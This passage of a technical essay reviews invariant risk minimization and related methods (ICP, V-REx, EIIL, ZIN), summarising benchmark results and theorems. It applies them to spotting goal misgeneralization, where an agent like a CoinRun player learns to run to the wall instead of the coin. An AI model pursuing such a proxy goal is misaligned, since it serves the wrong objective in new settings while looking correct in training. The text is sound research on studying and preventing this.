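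A weak penalty would not be enough, though. ERM's solution has a total error below 2, and its slope is only about 0.6 in magnitude in each environment, so its penalty is about $0.69\lambda$. The predictor that uses only the cause scores better only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 41. The user could not tell from the two environments that $\lambda$ should be that large, and the choice of $\lambda$ matters in nearly every experiment with IRM.

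Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across enough sufficiently different training environments carries over to new environments, but they could not prove the same for nonlinear models. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that IRMv1 can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems, and can then generalize worse than ERM.

Unlike ICP, IRMv1 does not select a set of variables or bound false inclusions. It always returns a trained network, even when the environments are uninformative, and an observer has to test the network to find out which features it uses. This is a minor drawback for a designer, who mainly needs the network to behave well, but a serious one for an observer who wants to identify a goal. However, IRM can work when no observed variable is a cause. Arjovsky and colleagues showed this in simulations with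 ten causal and ten non-causal features. In half of the set-ups, they scrambled the features so that each observed variable was a mixture of all twenty. With three training environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and ICP in all eight set-ups. ICP, as usual, rejected most of the true causes.

### Colored MNIST

To test invariant risk minimization on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from the MNIST handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. A rule that recognizes every digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. They also coloured each image red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of images in the test environment.

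Colour alone gives the right label in 85% of the training images, so it predicts better than shape during training. But colour is a nuisance feature, and the only evidence of this in the training data is that its accuracy is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. The researchers compared ERM, IRM and a control, ERM trained on greyscale versions of the same images. Each accuracy is an average over ten runs.

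| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM relied on colour and did far worse than guessing in the test environment. IRM made little use of colour, which lowered its training accuracy to almost 17 points below ERM's. It still depended on colour somewhat, since its test accuracy was about six points below the greyscale control's. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that this remaining dependence comes from the most confident predictions, where there are too few images to estimate small differences between the environments.

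Optimizing for the worst training environment, another common way to make predictors robust, would not have helped, because even in its worse training environment the colour rule is wrong in only 20% of cases, while the shape rule is wrong in 25% of cases in both.

### Risk extrapolation

The best-known variant of IRM makes direct use of the fact that the colour rule's error differs between environments and the shape rule's does not. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalize the variance of the risks across the *m* training environments:

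$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\Phi),\dots,R^m(\Phi)\big).$$

They call this method V-REx. The number $\beta$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in IRMv1. If the risk in Colored MNIST is the share of wrong answers, the colour rule has risks of 0.20 and 0.10 in the two training environments, which add up to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule has a risk of 0.25 in both, so its sum is 0.50 and its variance is zero. The shape rule therefore scores better on the V-REx objective once $\beta$ exceeds 80, even though it makes more errors in each training environment.

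The name comes from extending a trend. If the error changes when the link between colour and label weakens from 90% to 80%, it will probably change much more if the link reverses. A predictor with equal risks in the training environments should be less sensitive to further change in the same direction.

Equal risks are not quite the same as an invariant relation to *Y*, and V-REx would choose the wrong predictor in the example with the cause and the effect. The invariant predictor there has risks of 10 and 20, because *Y* is noisier in the second environment, while ERM's solution has risks of 0.92 and 0.96. ERM's solution is better on both terms of the formula, so no value of $\beta$ would make V-REx choose the cause. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that IRM has the advantage when some environments are inherently noisier than others. V-REx did better in their experiments when the environments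 also differed in how often various inputs occurred, a kind of change that IRM largely does not account for. These experiments included modified versions of Colored MNIST and simulated robotics tasks.

A designer's choice between the two methods depends on whether success is equally predictable in every training environment. In a game where luck matters more on some levels than on others, V-REx would penalize an agent's correct estimate of its chances of success.

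### Tuning and the DomainBed comparison

Krueger and colleagues also noticed that the original Colored MNIST experiments had used the test environment to choose settings such as $\lambda$. This matters because relying on colour improves accuracy on ordinary validation data, which comes from the training environments, just as it does in training.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much difference the tuning makes. Both researchers also co-wrote the IRM paper. They built a test suite called DomainBed from seven image datasets, each with several environments, and trained 45,900 networks to compare ERM with eight other methods. They used each environment in turn as the test environment and tried three ways of choosing the settings. The table shows average test accuracy in percent.

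| Data used to choose settings | Colored MNIST: ERM | Colored MNIST: IRM | All seven datasets: ERM | All seven datasets: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training environments | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| One training environment left out at a time | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Taken from the test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that IRM had a clear advantage on Colored MNIST only when they used the test environment to choose the settings. They do not regard this as a valid way to compare methods, since the goal is to do well in an unseen environment. Their figures are not comparable with the original ones, because they are averages over all three choices of test environment.

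This result makes it unclear how much IRM would help a designer keep a proxy out of an agent's goal. To tune IRM well, the designer seems to need a distinguishing environment, such as a few CoinRun levels with the coin away from the wall. But the designer could also train on those levels directly, and Langosco and colleagues found that including even a small share of them helped a great deal.

Across all seven datasets, none of the eight alternatives beat ERM by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports similar results with the same suite, with averages of 63.3% for ERM and 61.6% for IRM over five of the datasets. IRM was one to one and a half points ahead on two of them and seven points behind on DomainNet. Krueger and colleagues report that V-REx was also no better than ERM on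 DomainBed.

These benchmarks fairly test whether IRM is a good default for image recognition, but they are poorly suited to testing whether it can remove a nuisance feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environments differ in what the images look like (photographs in one and cartoons in another, for example), but probably not in how the right label depends on the image. If no feature's relation to *Y* changes between training environments, IRM's constraint has no feature to exclude.

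### Tests on text

Experiments on text have come closer to the case IRM was made for, because researchers built the environments around a known nuisance feature.

Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), tested IRM on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They started with a toy version in which single letters replaced the sentences and an added letter indicated the correct answer in 80% or 90% of training cases. When the added letter always indicated the wrong answer in the test, ERM got 0% right and IRM got 100%.

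IRM's advantage shrank as the data became more natural. With real sentences, a pretrained language model and an artificial marker as the nuisance feature, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5% when the marker was always misleading. A model trained without any markers scored 88.9%. The next test used a bias already in the dataset, where the wording of the second sentence often reveals the answer. For example, second sentences containing "not" tend to contradict the first. On examples where this clue was misleading, IRM scored 65.1% and ERM 62.6%, a difference about as large as the variation between IRM's training runs. Where the clue was correct, IRM scored six points lower than ERM.

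The gains were small mainly because the marker agreed with the label in only 80% of cases on average, while the sentences alone were enough for about 90% accuracy. ERM was therefore less likely to rely on the marker than on the nuisance features in the toy task and Colored MNIST, where the researchers had added enough label noise to make those features the better predictors.

Dranker and colleagues found that IRM did best when data was plentiful and the nuisance feature appeared in most examples and strongly predicted the label. With less data, some runs collapsed into a predictor that ignored its input. The error term in IRMv1 is supposed to prevent this, but the researchers found no reliable way to set $\lambda$ so that it did. IRM reduced reliance on the feature that varied across the training environments, but it gave no advantage on two outside test sets that contained related but different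 biases.

The most favourable results so far come from *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained classifiers on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, and linked a nuisance feature to the label in three ways. In the first, the label determined which code word they inserted throughout the text. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. In the third, they selected examples so that a feature of the text and the label tended to occur together. Each combination of text type and link had two training environments in which the link differed in strength, and a test environment in which it was reversed.

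IRM beat ERM in the test environment in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The largest gain was on film descriptions with inserted code words, where ERM scored 14.7% and IRM 72.8%. On data like the training data, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM. When the two training environments were identical, IRM had no difference between them to use and did no better than ERM. Even a small difference often helped, and larger ones tended to help more.

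Two details make the nine wins less decisive than they appear. Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by accuracy in test conditions, much as in the original Colored MNIST experiments, although IRM's advantage with the code words was usually large at all four values they tried. The search results also conflict with the main result for the nuisance feature that came from a hidden variable. In the search, ERM was two to five points ahead of IRM at the chosen $\lambda$, on all three datasets and at every level of label noise.

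The search also shows that IRM's advantage over ERM depends on label noise. On news articles with code words, ERM scored 80.7% and IRM 73.3% without noise. With noise in 25% of the labels, ERM fell to 30.9% and IRM scored 80.5%. IRM is worth using when the stable features predict *Y* less well than the nuisance feature does. When the stable features predict *Y* well and are easy to learn, ERM tends to learn them anyway.

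Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a link that already existed in their data, between gender and profession in online biographies. They took ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and selected training environments in which people's gender matched the usual one for their profession in 99% and 80% of cases. When the link was reversed in the test data, accuracy averaged 43% with ERM and 79% with IRM. The gain was largest for professions with similar biographies, where gender is most useful as a clue. For attorneys and paralegals, however, IRM reached only 47%, worse than guessing.

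In another test, the nuisance feature was an actor's name inserted into film reviews, usually Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. A misleading name reduced ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points. For IRM with $\lambda=10$, the reduction was 14.6 points, and overall test accuracy was slightly higher than ERM's. With $\lambda=100$, the reduction was 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.4%. A designer would have to decide how much overall accuracy to give up for less reliance on the name.

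Each of these classifiers was a small linear layer trained on top of a fixed language model. The study therefore does not show how IRM would perform if training changed the whole network, as it does when an agent learns to play a game from pixels.

### Causal features in data that nobody arranged

Both text studies depended on researchers knowing the nuisance feature and arranging the environments to expose it. A designer may not know which proxy to worry about, and would then have to rely on whatever differences exist between the available environments.

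Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), studied this situation in 16 prediction tasks from areas such as health, employment and education. One task was to predict whether a person had diabetes, and the environments were racial groups. For each task, they used published research to pick features that almost certainly influence *Y*, such as education and past smoking for diabetes. They also made a longer list of features that arguably influence *Y*, such as obesity, which can be both a cause and a consequence of diabetes. They then trained standard models on each list and on all the available features.

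Within the margin of error, using all the features gave the best accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in new ones. Using only the causal features didn't reduce the loss of accuracy in a new environment either. In the five tasks with clear effects of *Y* among the features, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments. In the example with the cause and the effect, an invariant predictor should leave out this kind of feature.

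Eight tasks had enough environments to run IRM, V-REx and three related methods. None of these methods outperformed standard models trained on the longer list in any of those tasks. Nastl and Hardt report ICP results for six tasks, and ICP returned at least one parent in only one of them.

The short lists were a severe test of the causal approach. The diabetes list had four of 25 features, and the list for deaths in hospital had five of 7,491. In seven tasks, the models trained on the short list did little more than predict the most common outcome. These lists almost certainly leave out some parents of *Y*, and an incomplete set of parents need not predict stably. The longer lists are less incomplete, but they did not beat the full set of features either.

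A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), argues that the study did not check whether the relation between the selected features and *Y* was stable across the environments. Several of the causal features had an unstable relation to *Y*, while some non-causal features had a stable one and were therefore useful. On this reading, the experiments show that the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these datasets, not that stable predictors generalize badly. Nastl and Hardt largely agree about the assumptions and say their findings do not contradict the theory, but they think its supporters now have to produce real datasets in which the assumptions hold.

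The two sides are also partly measuring different things. An invariant predictor protects against the worst case, in which a nuisance feature becomes useless or misleading, but it does so by ignoring information that is often still helpful. If the environments differ only mildly, ignoring that information reduces accuracy more than the protection improves it. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features gave the best accuracy in a new environment only after a strong shift. Moving the coin in CoinRun is such a shift, because it removes most of the connection between the wall and the reward.

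## What the assumptions require of a goal

Real datasets often violate the assumptions behind causal prediction. Whether a goal satisfies them is a separate question, and the answer differs between a designer, for whom *Y* is usually the reward, and an observer, for whom *Y* is usually some aspect of the agent's behaviour.

| Assumption | For the designer | For the observer |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism produces *Y* in every environment | The rule for giving reward never changes | The agent's goal, beliefs and skill never change |
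| The features contain the goal or allow its recovery | The agent's input shows what the reward depends on | The records show what the agent responds to |
| Every record has an environment label | Usually true, since the designer builds the environments | Often false for logs of a deployed agent |
| The proxy carries information about *Y* beyond what the goal feature gives | Usually false if a program computes the reward | Often true, since behaviour is noisy and leaves traces |

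ICP and IRM can be valid without the last of these, but they then have little to add to ERM.

### One mechanism in every environment

ICP requires that no environment intervenes on *Y*. Arjovsky and colleagues relax this slightly, counting an intervention as valid if the causal graph still has no loops, the average of *Y* given its parents stays the same, and the variance of *Y* given its parents stays within finite limits.

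A programmed reward such as CoinRun's easily meets this standard. The return meets it less easily, because the return from a given position depends on what the agent does next. As the agent learns, the same position leads to higher returns, so the relation between position and return changes even if the levels stay the same. A designer who predicts the return instead of the reward would therefore have to compare environments under a single fixed policy.

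The observer's version is more demanding because behaviour depends on skill and beliefs as well as on the goal. Suppose an agent wants the coin and reaches it in 90% of easy levels and 60% of hard ones. If *Y* is whether the agent reaches a certain spot, the probability of *Y* when the coin is there is 0.9 in easy levels and 0.6 in hard ones. With enough data, both ICP and IRM would treat the coin's position as an unstable predictor, even though the goal is the same in both environments. Choosing a *Y* that depends less on skill, such as the direction in which the agent sets off, would reduce the problem.

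A goal that depends on context violates the assumption more directly. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, analyze a model that fits this case:

$$Y = X_1 + c(e)\,X_2 + \varepsilon,\qquad X_3 = Y + N(0,1).$$

The number $c(e)$ is 1 in some environments and −1 in others. Within an environment, $X_1$, $X_2$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ have mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$. For example, let $Y$ be how strongly a delivery robot favours a route, $X_1$ how short the route is, $X_2$ how many people are on it, and $X_3$ a noisy record of the robot's choice. The robot seeks people out by day and avoids them at night.

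IRM keeps only $X_1$, because the effect of $X_2$ reverses between day and night. An observer would conclude that the robot cares about distance and is indifferent to people, when it gives the two equal weight. The predictor's mean squared error is $2\sigma^2$, twice what it would be if it used $X_2$ correctly.

Choraria and colleagues propose *partial invariance* as a repair. They group the environments that have the same value of $c(e)$ and run IRM within each group. $X_2$ then has a stable effect inside each group, while IRM can still discard $X_3$. The groups are hard to find because ten environments can be divided into two groups in 511 ways, and twenty in 524,287 ways. The researchers therefore rely on side information about which environments are alike, such as the community a text comes from. Predicting behaviour in a new environment also requires knowing which group it belongs to.

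Grouping also weakens the test. If each environment is its own group, every feature passes, including $X_3$. Choraria and colleagues expect ERM to outperform both versions of IRM when all the available features are causes of *Y*, so partial invariance is useful only when there are nuisance features to remove.

If the observer can record the context, a simpler fix is to include it as a feature. With the time of day in the data, "seek people by day and avoid them at night" is a single goal that holds in every environment. But if the environment label becomes a feature, a single goal can fit any behaviour, so comparing environments no longer rules anything out.

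Goals with several parts are less of a problem. Suppose a game gives a reward for either a coin or a gem, and one environment contains only coins while another contains only gems. The coin alone is not a stable predictor, because a run without a coin never earns a reward in the first environment but sometimes does in the second. The gem alone fails for the same reason. Together they predict the reward perfectly in both environments, and ICP returns the pair as long as the overall success rate differs between the two environments. If gems earned a larger reward in some environments than in others, however, the goal would depend on context, as the robot's does.

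A goal that changes during training misleads an observer who treats successive snapshots of the agent as environments. If early snapshots head for the wall and later ones for the coin, neither position predicts behaviour consistently across snapshots. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) similarly warns that, for systems that keep learning after deployment, treating periods of time as environments would discard genuinely new patterns. If ICP rejected every subset, the observer would at least have evidence that an assumption had failed.

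### Features that the data contain

The input to IRM must contain the goal feature in some form, though not necessarily as a separate variable. In Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem for linear models, the input is $X=S(Z_1,Z_2)$, where $Z_1$ is the stable features, $Z_2$ is everything else, and $S$ mixes the two. The theorem requires some function $\tilde S$ that recovers the stable features exactly, so that $\tilde S(S(z_1,z_2))=z_1$.

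The designer must therefore give the agent input that shows whatever the reward depends on. If the coin is off the screen, no representation of that frame can recover it. Trinh and colleagues' findings suggest that even when the coin is visible, training may not produce a network that detects it.

An observer needs records of what the agent responds to, which may differ from what is really there. If painted coins fool an agent, its path depends on the position of anything that looks like a coin. Records that list only real coins would make the agent's goal seem erratic.

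A missing feature can also make a constant goal appear to vary. Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*, use the example of shorts, ice cream and sunshine. Shorts predict ice cream well on sunny days but not on others, so in data without the weather, the relation between them shifts for no visible reason. Similarly, a robot might go to its charger when its battery is low and deliver parcels otherwise. Suppose the battery is low in 20% of runs in one building and 60% in another. An observer without battery readings sees the robot choose the charger three times as often in the second building and may infer a different goal. Battery readings would show that the robot follows the same rule in both buildings.

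### Environment labels

An observer may have logs with no record of which conditions produced which entries. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to infer the missing environment labels from the data. Their method, EIIL, starts from a reference classifier, usually one trained with ERM. It keeps this classifier fixed and gives each example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, adjusting the probabilities to maximize IRMv1's gradient penalty. It then trains a new network on the inferred environments with IRM or a similar method.

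In Colored MNIST, the ERM classifier relies mostly on colour. The split that most violates this classifier's invariance puts the images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other, so colour is right in 100% of one environment and 0% of the other, compared with 80% and 90% in the original environments. EIIL also did well on photographs of land birds and water birds, most of them against matching backgrounds, where it improved accuracy on the worst-performing group by 18% relative to ordinary training.

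All this depends on the reference classifier having picked up the nuisance feature. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that we cannot tell from pooled data whether it has. The paper compares two ways of generating the same pooled data. In Colored MNIST, the invariant feature is shape, which agrees with the label in 75% of images in both training environments, while colour agrees in 80% of images in one and 90% in the other. In a second dataset, the invariant feature is colour, which agrees with the label in 85% of images in both environments, while shape agrees in 80% of images in one and 70% in the other.

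Pooling the two environments in equal amounts gives the same frequencies in both cases. Shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of images, only colour does in 21.25%, only shape does in 11.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. A method that uses only these frequencies cannot determine which feature to keep. Lin and colleagues trained networks on both datasets and tested them in an environment where the nuisance feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

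| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape is invariant | Colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature only | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL slightly outperformed IRM on the original dataset but failed badly on the new one, where it removed the feature it should have kept. Lin and colleagues prove that this problem is general, because for any pooled data of this kind, some other process with different invariant features would generate exactly the same data. Collecting more of it therefore cannot determine which features are invariant.

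The same thing could happen with a goal. Suppose the reference model in a game with noisy rewards predicts reward from the wall. EIIL would separate the runs in which the wall predicted reward correctly from those in which it did not, and the new network would learn to ignore the wall. If the reference model used the coin instead, the new network would learn to ignore the coin.

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, therefore uses an additional variable *Z*, such as the time or place of each record, to divide the data. They prove that two conditions on *Z* are necessary and, under some further assumptions, sufficient. First, *Z* must give no information about *Y* beyond what the invariant features give. Second, for every nuisance feature, some division based on *Z* must produce groups between which the feature's relation to *Y* differs.

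In one simulation, *Z* was time, and a nuisance feature agreed with *Y* in 99.9% of cases in the first half of a period and 70% in the second. ZIN scored 85.4% in the worst test environment, almost as much as IRM with the true environment labels, while ERM scored 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. With a less informative *Z*, ZIN may do no better than ERM. In another test, the task was to detect smiles in photographs, and smiling was linked to gender in the training data. ZIN and ERM both scored 47.6% in the worst case when *Z* was one extra annotation per photograph. With seven annotations, ZIN scored 67.3%.

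An observer could use the date, the user or the place of deployment as *Z*, as long as the agent's goal does not depend on them. Sorting runs by what the agent did, or by whether it succeeded, would not work. In the invented coin game, sorting by success would make success certain in one environment and impossible in the other, whether or not the player reached the coin, so the coin would look like an unstable predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues also warn against splitting data by arbitrary variables.

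### When a proxy adds information

Suppose that *C* is the goal feature, *W* is the proxy, and *W* gives no information about *Y* beyond what *C* gives. With the usual measures of error, ERM's ideal solution is the average of *Y* given the whole input, and in this case

$$E[Y\mid C,W]=E[Y\mid C].$$

So the best predictor on the pooled data already ignores the proxy, and comparing environments adds nothing, as in the invented coin game.

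Colored MNIST is different because Arjovsky and colleagues chose each image's colour according to the label after the random flips. Colour therefore contains information about the flip that the digit's shape does not. In the pooled training data, when shape and colour indicate the same label, that label is correct 94% of the time. When they disagree, shape indicates the correct label only 35% of the time. A learner therefore minimizes its average error by following the colour.

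In CoinRun, the wall is not generated from the reward. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls an invariant feature *fully informative* if the rest of the input adds nothing about *Y*. By this definition the coin is fully informative, while the digit shapes in Colored MNIST are only *partially informative*.

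Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, work out how this affects the choice between ERM and IRM. If the average value of *Y* for any given input is the same in every environment, and every environment covers all possible inputs, both methods approach the same ideal predictor and need similar amounts of data. If a nuisance feature is an effect of *Y*, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased however much data it has. In those cases, IRM comes close to the right predictor in the linear and polynomial models they study, given enough suitable environments.

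The original CoinRun levels don't meet the coverage condition, because almost no run reaches the wall without the coin. The data therefore barely constrain what a predictor does in that case. Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere supplies the missing cases, and ERM's ideal solution then depends only on the coin. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that a small share of such levels made a large difference to ordinary training.

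But real training can fall well short of the ideal solution. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues made a version of Colored MNIST without label noise. They coloured the digits at random, then selected images so that colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% at test time. Although shape fully determined the label, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues count both ERM and IRM as failures on this dataset, and neither had a clear advantage. In another version, where a hidden common cause linked colour and label, ERM had an error rate of 70% and IRM 45%, which is only a little better than guessing.

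Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues explain why invariance may not help when the goal feature is fully informative. In their simplest example, *Y* always equals *C*, which is 0 or 1, and the proxy *W* usually has the same value. Consider a classifier that answers "yes" when

$$C+0.9\,W\ \ge\ 0.95.$$

The classifier is right for every combination of zeros and ones, so it makes no errors in any training environment and satisfies IRM's constraint on the error rate, however many such environments there are. But when *W* is 2, it answers "yes" even if *C* is 0. An agent with a similar mixture of goals would behave perfectly until it met an unusually strong version of the proxy. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which penalizes unnecessary information in the representation, and prove that it helps if the training data cover the range of the invariant features.

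A proxy also becomes informative if the network perceives the goal feature poorly. Suppose the player reaches the coin in half of all runs, the network detects whether this happened correctly 80% of the time, reaching the wall matches reaching the coin 90% of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent. When the network detects that the player reached the coin but the player missed the wall, the probability that the player reached the coin is 0.08/0.26, or 31%. A network trained with ERM would then rely on the wall more than on its detection of the coin. IRM could reduce that reliance if the wall's accuracy varied between environments, but better perception would address the problem more directly.

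As a rough guide, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that ERM has a good chance of success when people produce the labels by looking at the input, because the relation between input and label then tends to be stable. They contrast this with predicting the result of a biopsy from an X-ray, where nobody derives the result from the image. A reward that a program computes from the state of a game resembles the human labels. IRM is more useful to a designer when the reward is noisy and the agent can see an effect of it, such as a score display.

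Traces of the agent's behaviour are an observer's main source of extra information. Footprints, for example, predict where an agent went better than its goal does. The observer can remove most of these traces without statistics by leaving out everything recorded after the agent chose.

### Goal misgeneralization as causal confusion

These methods are appealing partly because goal misgeneralization may be a kind of causal confusion, in which a model learns to depend on features that accompany an outcome without causing it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) makes this connection, with CoinRun as its example. If the connection is right, methods that separate causes from merely correlated features should help agents learn the intended goal.

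The most serious objection is a proof by Friedl and colleagues that an agent can misgeneralize its goal even if its model of the world is entirely correct. This can happen when two goals call for the same best behaviour in every training condition but conflict in some new one. An agent that has a correct world model and competently pursues the wrong goal behaves in training exactly as the right goal requires, so training does not penalize it. In the new condition, it does very badly by the right goal. In CoinRun, such an agent's world model would correctly show that the coin produces the reward, but the agent would still run to the wall.

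The proof shows that such an agent is possible, not that training is likely to produce one. It assumes that training may produce any capable agent that performs optimally under the training conditions.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, reach a related conclusion about an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world changes and one of reward. A better world model normally makes the agent's behaviour more competent, but it could worsen goal misgeneralization if the reward model is biased, because the agent would plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

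The causal-confusion claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. When an agent chooses its actions using a learned prediction of reward, a mistake about what causes the reward can give it the wrong goal, and IRM might correct that mistake. But if training shapes behaviour directly, an agent can have accurate beliefs about the reward and still have a different goal, so correcting its predictions may have no effect. An observer also cannot infer the agent's goal from what the agent knows about the reward.

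The distinction also affects what to expect from larger models. Kirk and Krueger discuss the argument that models compress their data better as they grow, and that better compression favours the true causal structure over shallow patterns. By that argument, causal confusion should fade with scale. But the agent in Friedl and colleagues' proof already has the true causal structure, so its wrong goal would remain.

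### Invariance as a mark of what is real

There is also a philosophical argument for looking for invariance. In *Invariances* (2001), the philosopher Robert Nozick held that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer. In special relativity, for example, an object's length is not objective by this standard because it depends on who measures it, but the space-time interval, a certain combination of distance and time, is objective because it is the same for every observer.

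Lopez-Paz applies this view to machine learning. If the claim that Berlin is the capital of France appears often enough in a language model's training text, the model will assign it a high probability even though it is false. People would reject the claim because newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers all contradict it. Lopez-Paz concludes that agreement across independent sources is a better sign of truth than probability under one distribution. He presents IRM as a version of Nozick's account in which the environments are the transformations.

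If we extend the argument to agents, an agent's real goal would be whatever explains its behaviour under every relevant change of circumstances. "Go to the wall" might then be a real goal or just a description that happens to fit the training levels.

To use invariance as a test, someone has to decide which changes are relevant. Length is invariant under the transformations of Newtonian mechanics but not under those of relativity. For this reason, Nozick conceded that invariance cannot be a complete criterion of objectivity. On his account, scientists discover the objective facts and the admissible transformations together, using each to revise the other. Lopez-Paz accepts this and cites the philosopher Federica Russo's conclusion that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing environments.

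Which changes count as relevant can determine which goal is identified. If the only relevant changes are new layouts with the coin still at the wall, "get to the wall" is as invariant as "get the coin". If moving the coin also counts, at most one of the two is invariant. If retraining the agent counts as well, no goal is invariant, since enough retraining could replace any of them. A designer's choice of relevant changes depends partly on values; moving the coin counts because the designer cares about the coin.

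Lopez-Paz regards a different objection as the main one, which is that with enough data, a model might encounter every correlation in every environment and not need a separate principle of invariance. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments. This is a reasonable answer, but it also means no finite set of tests can establish that a goal is invariant everywhere.

A goal can be real without being invariant. A person who wants ice cream only on hot days really does want it on those days. The philosopher James Woodward's more modest view, which Lopez-Paz also discusses, suits goals better. Woodward treats invariance as relative, so a claim of invariance is incomplete unless it specifies the changes it covers. An observer could then report that an agent pursues the coin when the layout and the coin's position change, without claiming anything about untested changes.

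## What goes wrong with too few environments

A comparison of environments can reveal a proxy only if the environments differ in the right ways, and several theorems say how many a method needs. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the first such result for IRM. It covers linear models in which the input has *d* dimensions and the learned representation has rank *r*, meaning that it passes on *r* independent features. If IRM's constraint holds in at least

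$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, the resulting predictor is invariant in every other environment that the model allows. With *d* = 10 and *r* = 5, this gives 10 − 5 + 2 = 7 environments.

The environments must also be in "general position", which roughly means that each one adds information that the others don't. Each environment then removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions.

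The condition is sufficient, but it requires many environments when the input is large. A two-colour image of 14 by 14 pixels has 392 input values, so a representation with ten features would need 422 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. The theorem also does not cover cases with fewer environments than the formula requires.

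### A threshold for linear models

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out both sides of the question for a simple model. The response variable *Y* is either +1 or −1, and it determines the averages of two groups of features:

$$Z_c\sim N(Y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad Z_n\sim N(Y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

$Z_c$ stands for the invariant features and $Z_n$ for the nuisance features. Each $\mu$ is a list of averages, one per feature, and $I$ means the noise in different features is independent and has the same variance. $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ vary. The learner sees only a mixture of all the features, but has unlimited data from each environment. As in Colored MNIST, the nuisance features carry information about *Y* that the invariant features lack, so ERM relies on them.

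Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that if there are more training environments than nuisance features, linear IRM finds the best predictor that uses only the invariant features. The proof assumes non-degeneracy conditions, which exclude certain coincidences among the environments' averages and variances.

If *m* is at most *q*, and no environment's nuisance averages are a weighted sum of the others', some predictor that uses nuisance features satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. It also has lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM's solution relies on nuisance features. If five of the ten input dimensions in the earlier example are nuisance features, five environments are too few and six are enough, one fewer than Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem requires. The same threshold applies to several variants of IRM, including V-REx.

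### A nuisance feature that looks invariant

A case with two nuisance features and two environments shows how IRM fails. Both features have variance 1. When *Y* is +1, their averages are (1, 0) in environment 1 and (0, 1) in environment 2. When *Y* is −1, their averages have the opposite signs. Neither feature is stable by itself, since each predicts *Y* in only one environment.

But the learner can combine the nuisance features into *T*, their sum divided by √2, which corresponds to the direction (1, 1)/√2. When *Y* is +1, *T* has average 1/√2 and variance 1 in both environments. The best coefficient for a Gaussian feature of this kind is twice its average divided by its variance, so the best coefficient for *T* is √2 in both environments. *T* therefore satisfies IRM's constraint even though it consists entirely of nuisance features.

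In a game, one level generator might tend to put the coin near a wall and another near a torch. Being near either one could then predict success equally well in both environments.

Suppose we add one invariant feature with an average of 0.5 when *Y* is +1 and a variance of 1. In a new environment, the nuisance averages are (−1, −1). If *Y* is equally often +1 and −1, the accuracies are as follows.

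| Features used | Both training environments | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 69% | 69% |
| *T* | 76% | 8% |
| Both | 81% | 19% |

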